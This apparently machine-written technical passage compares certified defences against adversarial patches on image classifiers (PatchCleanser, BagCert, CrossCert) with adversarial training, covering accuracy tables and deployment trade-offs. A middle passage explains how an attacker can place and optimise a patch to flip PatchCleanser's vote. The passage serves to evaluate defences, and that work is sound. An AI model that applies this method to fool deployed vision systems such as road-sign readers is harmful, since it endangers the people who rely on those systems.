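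The certified defence reduces accuracy on clean images of road signs. Mask-aware training alone lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 99.2% to 97.9%, and running double masking lowered it further to 93.7%. The complete system therefore misreads about 63 of every 1,000 ordinary signs, compared with 8 for the undefended network. Most signs never carry an adversarial patch, so a developer should weigh these errors against the protection the certificate provides.

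### Reading the gap between the two bounds

The gap between the two bounds for one system is the share of images that the attack did not break and the proof did not certify. Chiang and colleagues measured both bounds for networks trained on interval bounds, running the attacks on 400 images per dataset.

| Dataset and patch | Clean | Empirical | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×2 | 98.5% | 93.9% | 91.6% | 2.3 points |
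| MNIST, 5×5 | 92.9% | 66.1% | 62.0% | 4.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.6% | 3.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 33.9% | 29.1% | 24.9% | 4.2 points |

A small gap means the developer knows the system's robustness fairly exactly, but the system may still not be robust. The last network in the table has a small gap and still fails on most images. On road signs, the gap is 25.7 points for the mask-aware ResNet-50 and 69.8 points for the normally trained one.

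The gap can come from a loose proof or a weak attack, and a developer can test for each by changing only the proof or only the attack. On ImageNet, Metzen and Yatsura's tighter counting rule narrowed the gap by 4 points without changing the network. In the PatchCleanser test on 1,000 ImageNet images, a stronger attack alone closed more than half of a 13.6-point gap.

An attacker can also use a failed proof to decide where to place the patch. Trying every position would have taken far too long, so Metzen and Yatsura picked the position and rival class for which the worst-case vote count was least favourable to the true label, then ran 100 PGD steps there. They note that this may not be the best choice.

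A developer can do something similar with PatchCleanser. Suppose that the classifier predicts "ship" under each mask on its own but "truck" when masks 8 and 20 are both in place. The attacker puts the patch where only mask 8 hides it and optimises it to produce "truck" under all the other masks. Mask 8 still gives "ship", but adding mask 20 changes the prediction, so the defence rejects "ship" and returns "truck". If the attack succeeds, the image is vulnerable. If it fails after a long run, the certificate is probably missing because the proof is conservative.

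Across the BagCert models, accuracy under attack closely followed clean accuracy but not certified accuracy, so a developer should not choose a model by its certified accuracy alone.

An adversarially trained classifier usually has no useful lower bound on its accuracy under attack, so its developer can't compare the measured accuracy with such a bound. The developer can run a longer attack to see whether accuracy drops, but can't tell how far it could still fall.

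### Adversarial training inside a certified defence

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, including an adversarially trained one, but nobody seems to have measured whether adversarial training helps. The closest evidence is the gain that Saha and colleagues got from training on high-loss masks, which does not show what training on adversarial patches would do.

There is little obvious reason for adversarial training to raise certified accuracy, since PatchCleanser's check involves no adversarial pixels. Training on patches may help a network classify images with some parts missing, but perhaps not the parts that PatchCleanser masks. For an 8×8 patch on a 32×32 image, PatchCleanser's rule gives 25 masks of 12×12 pixels, and one of them hides the whole central region that Rao and colleagues always left uncovered in training. An adversarially trained road sign classifier could easily fail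 under that mask.

A gain is more likely on images without a certificate. When a patch is visible under most of the masks, a network that resists it will more often give the right label, making the vote harder for the attacker to control. For the mask-aware ResNet-50, this could add at most 33.7 points, the difference between its clean accuracy of 93.7% and its certified accuracy of 60.0%. The system already had 85.7% accuracy under the attack that Saxena and colleagues used, which leaves about 8 points to gain, though a stronger attack might leave more.

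Mixing masked and patched images in training might also lower certified accuracy, since the network would see fewer masked images. Part of this would be easy to test, because Rao and colleagues have published their code, and running the mask check on a network trained with it requires no new attack.

### Choosing by use

When latency is tight, adversarial training has a clear advantage because it leaves prediction time unchanged, and an attacker cannot slow the classifier down by making predictions on masked images disagree. But some certified defences are also fast. According to Xiang and colleagues, older fast defences fell 30 points or more behind the best ones, and the fastest versions of PatchCURE narrow that gap. PatchCleanser can also run with only four masks, though this lowers certified accuracy somewhat. For video, its developers suggest running it on only some of the frames, which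 could work if an adversarially trained classifier handled the rest. The certificates would then cover only the frames that PatchCleanser processed.

If even four masks take too long, the developer should compare PatchCURE and an adversarially trained network at the same speed and under the same attack. PatchCURE is the safer choice when their empirical accuracies are close, because it also has a certified lower bound on its accuracy under attack.

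A certificate doesn't cover patches larger than the size it assumes. Adversarial training often gives some robustness to them, but the developer has to test for it. If the patch size is unknown but the developer can name a largest plausible size, it makes more sense to certify against that. With PatchCleanser, overestimating the size lowers certified accuracy somewhat but barely reduces clean accuracy.

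BagCert is useful when the patch's shape is uncertain too. Metzen and Yatsura trained it for a range of patch sizes, and one CIFAR-10 model had at least 40% certified accuracy against 24-pixel rectangles of every shape they tried. When nobody can set a sensible limit on the patch, as with patterned clothing, adversarial training on varied attacks is the more practical starting point.

If a developer has a duty to show a guarantee, only a certified defence can meet it. An outside examiner with the model and the labelled test images can repeat the check and should get the same result, whereas an empirical result depends on the examiner's skill and computing budget. The developer still has to state the guarantee correctly, for example as "at least 60.0% of these test signs withstand any single square patch covering 2.4% of the image" rather than "the system is 60% safe from stickers".

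PatchCleanser is not enough if each answer needs its own guarantee, including answers for photographs that may already carry a patch. *MRCert* offers such a guarantee for some photographs, although a certified label can still be wrong. Adversarial training can improve the answers that have no certificate, and reported results against strong attacks are useful evidence about those answers.

The choice depends partly on whether a person can respond to alerts. An adversarially trained classifier always gives a label and raises no alert of its own, which suits a system with nobody to take over. If a person can check the image, certified detection is usually better, because its guarantee covers more images than that of certified recovery and the person can often see the patch.

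Some systems should alert a person only when the label is in doubt. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a guarantee for this case, called unwavering certification, under which the system returns the correct label and raises no alert, whatever allowed patch an attacker adds to a certified image. CrossCert runs two certified recovery defences, returns the label from one and uses the other as a check. With a vision transformer, up to 44.7% of ImageNet images and 78.8% of CIFAR-10 images had this guarantee.

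Zhou and colleagues also modify PatchCleanser so that it raises an alert when no mask passes the second round. On a certified image, the mask that hides the patch always passes, so an attacker cannot trigger that alert. On an uncertified image, a patch may still cause a false alert, or a wrong label with no alert. A system with no person to respond to alerts would need a safe automatic fallback, and Metzen and Yatsura suggest a fast certified classifier.
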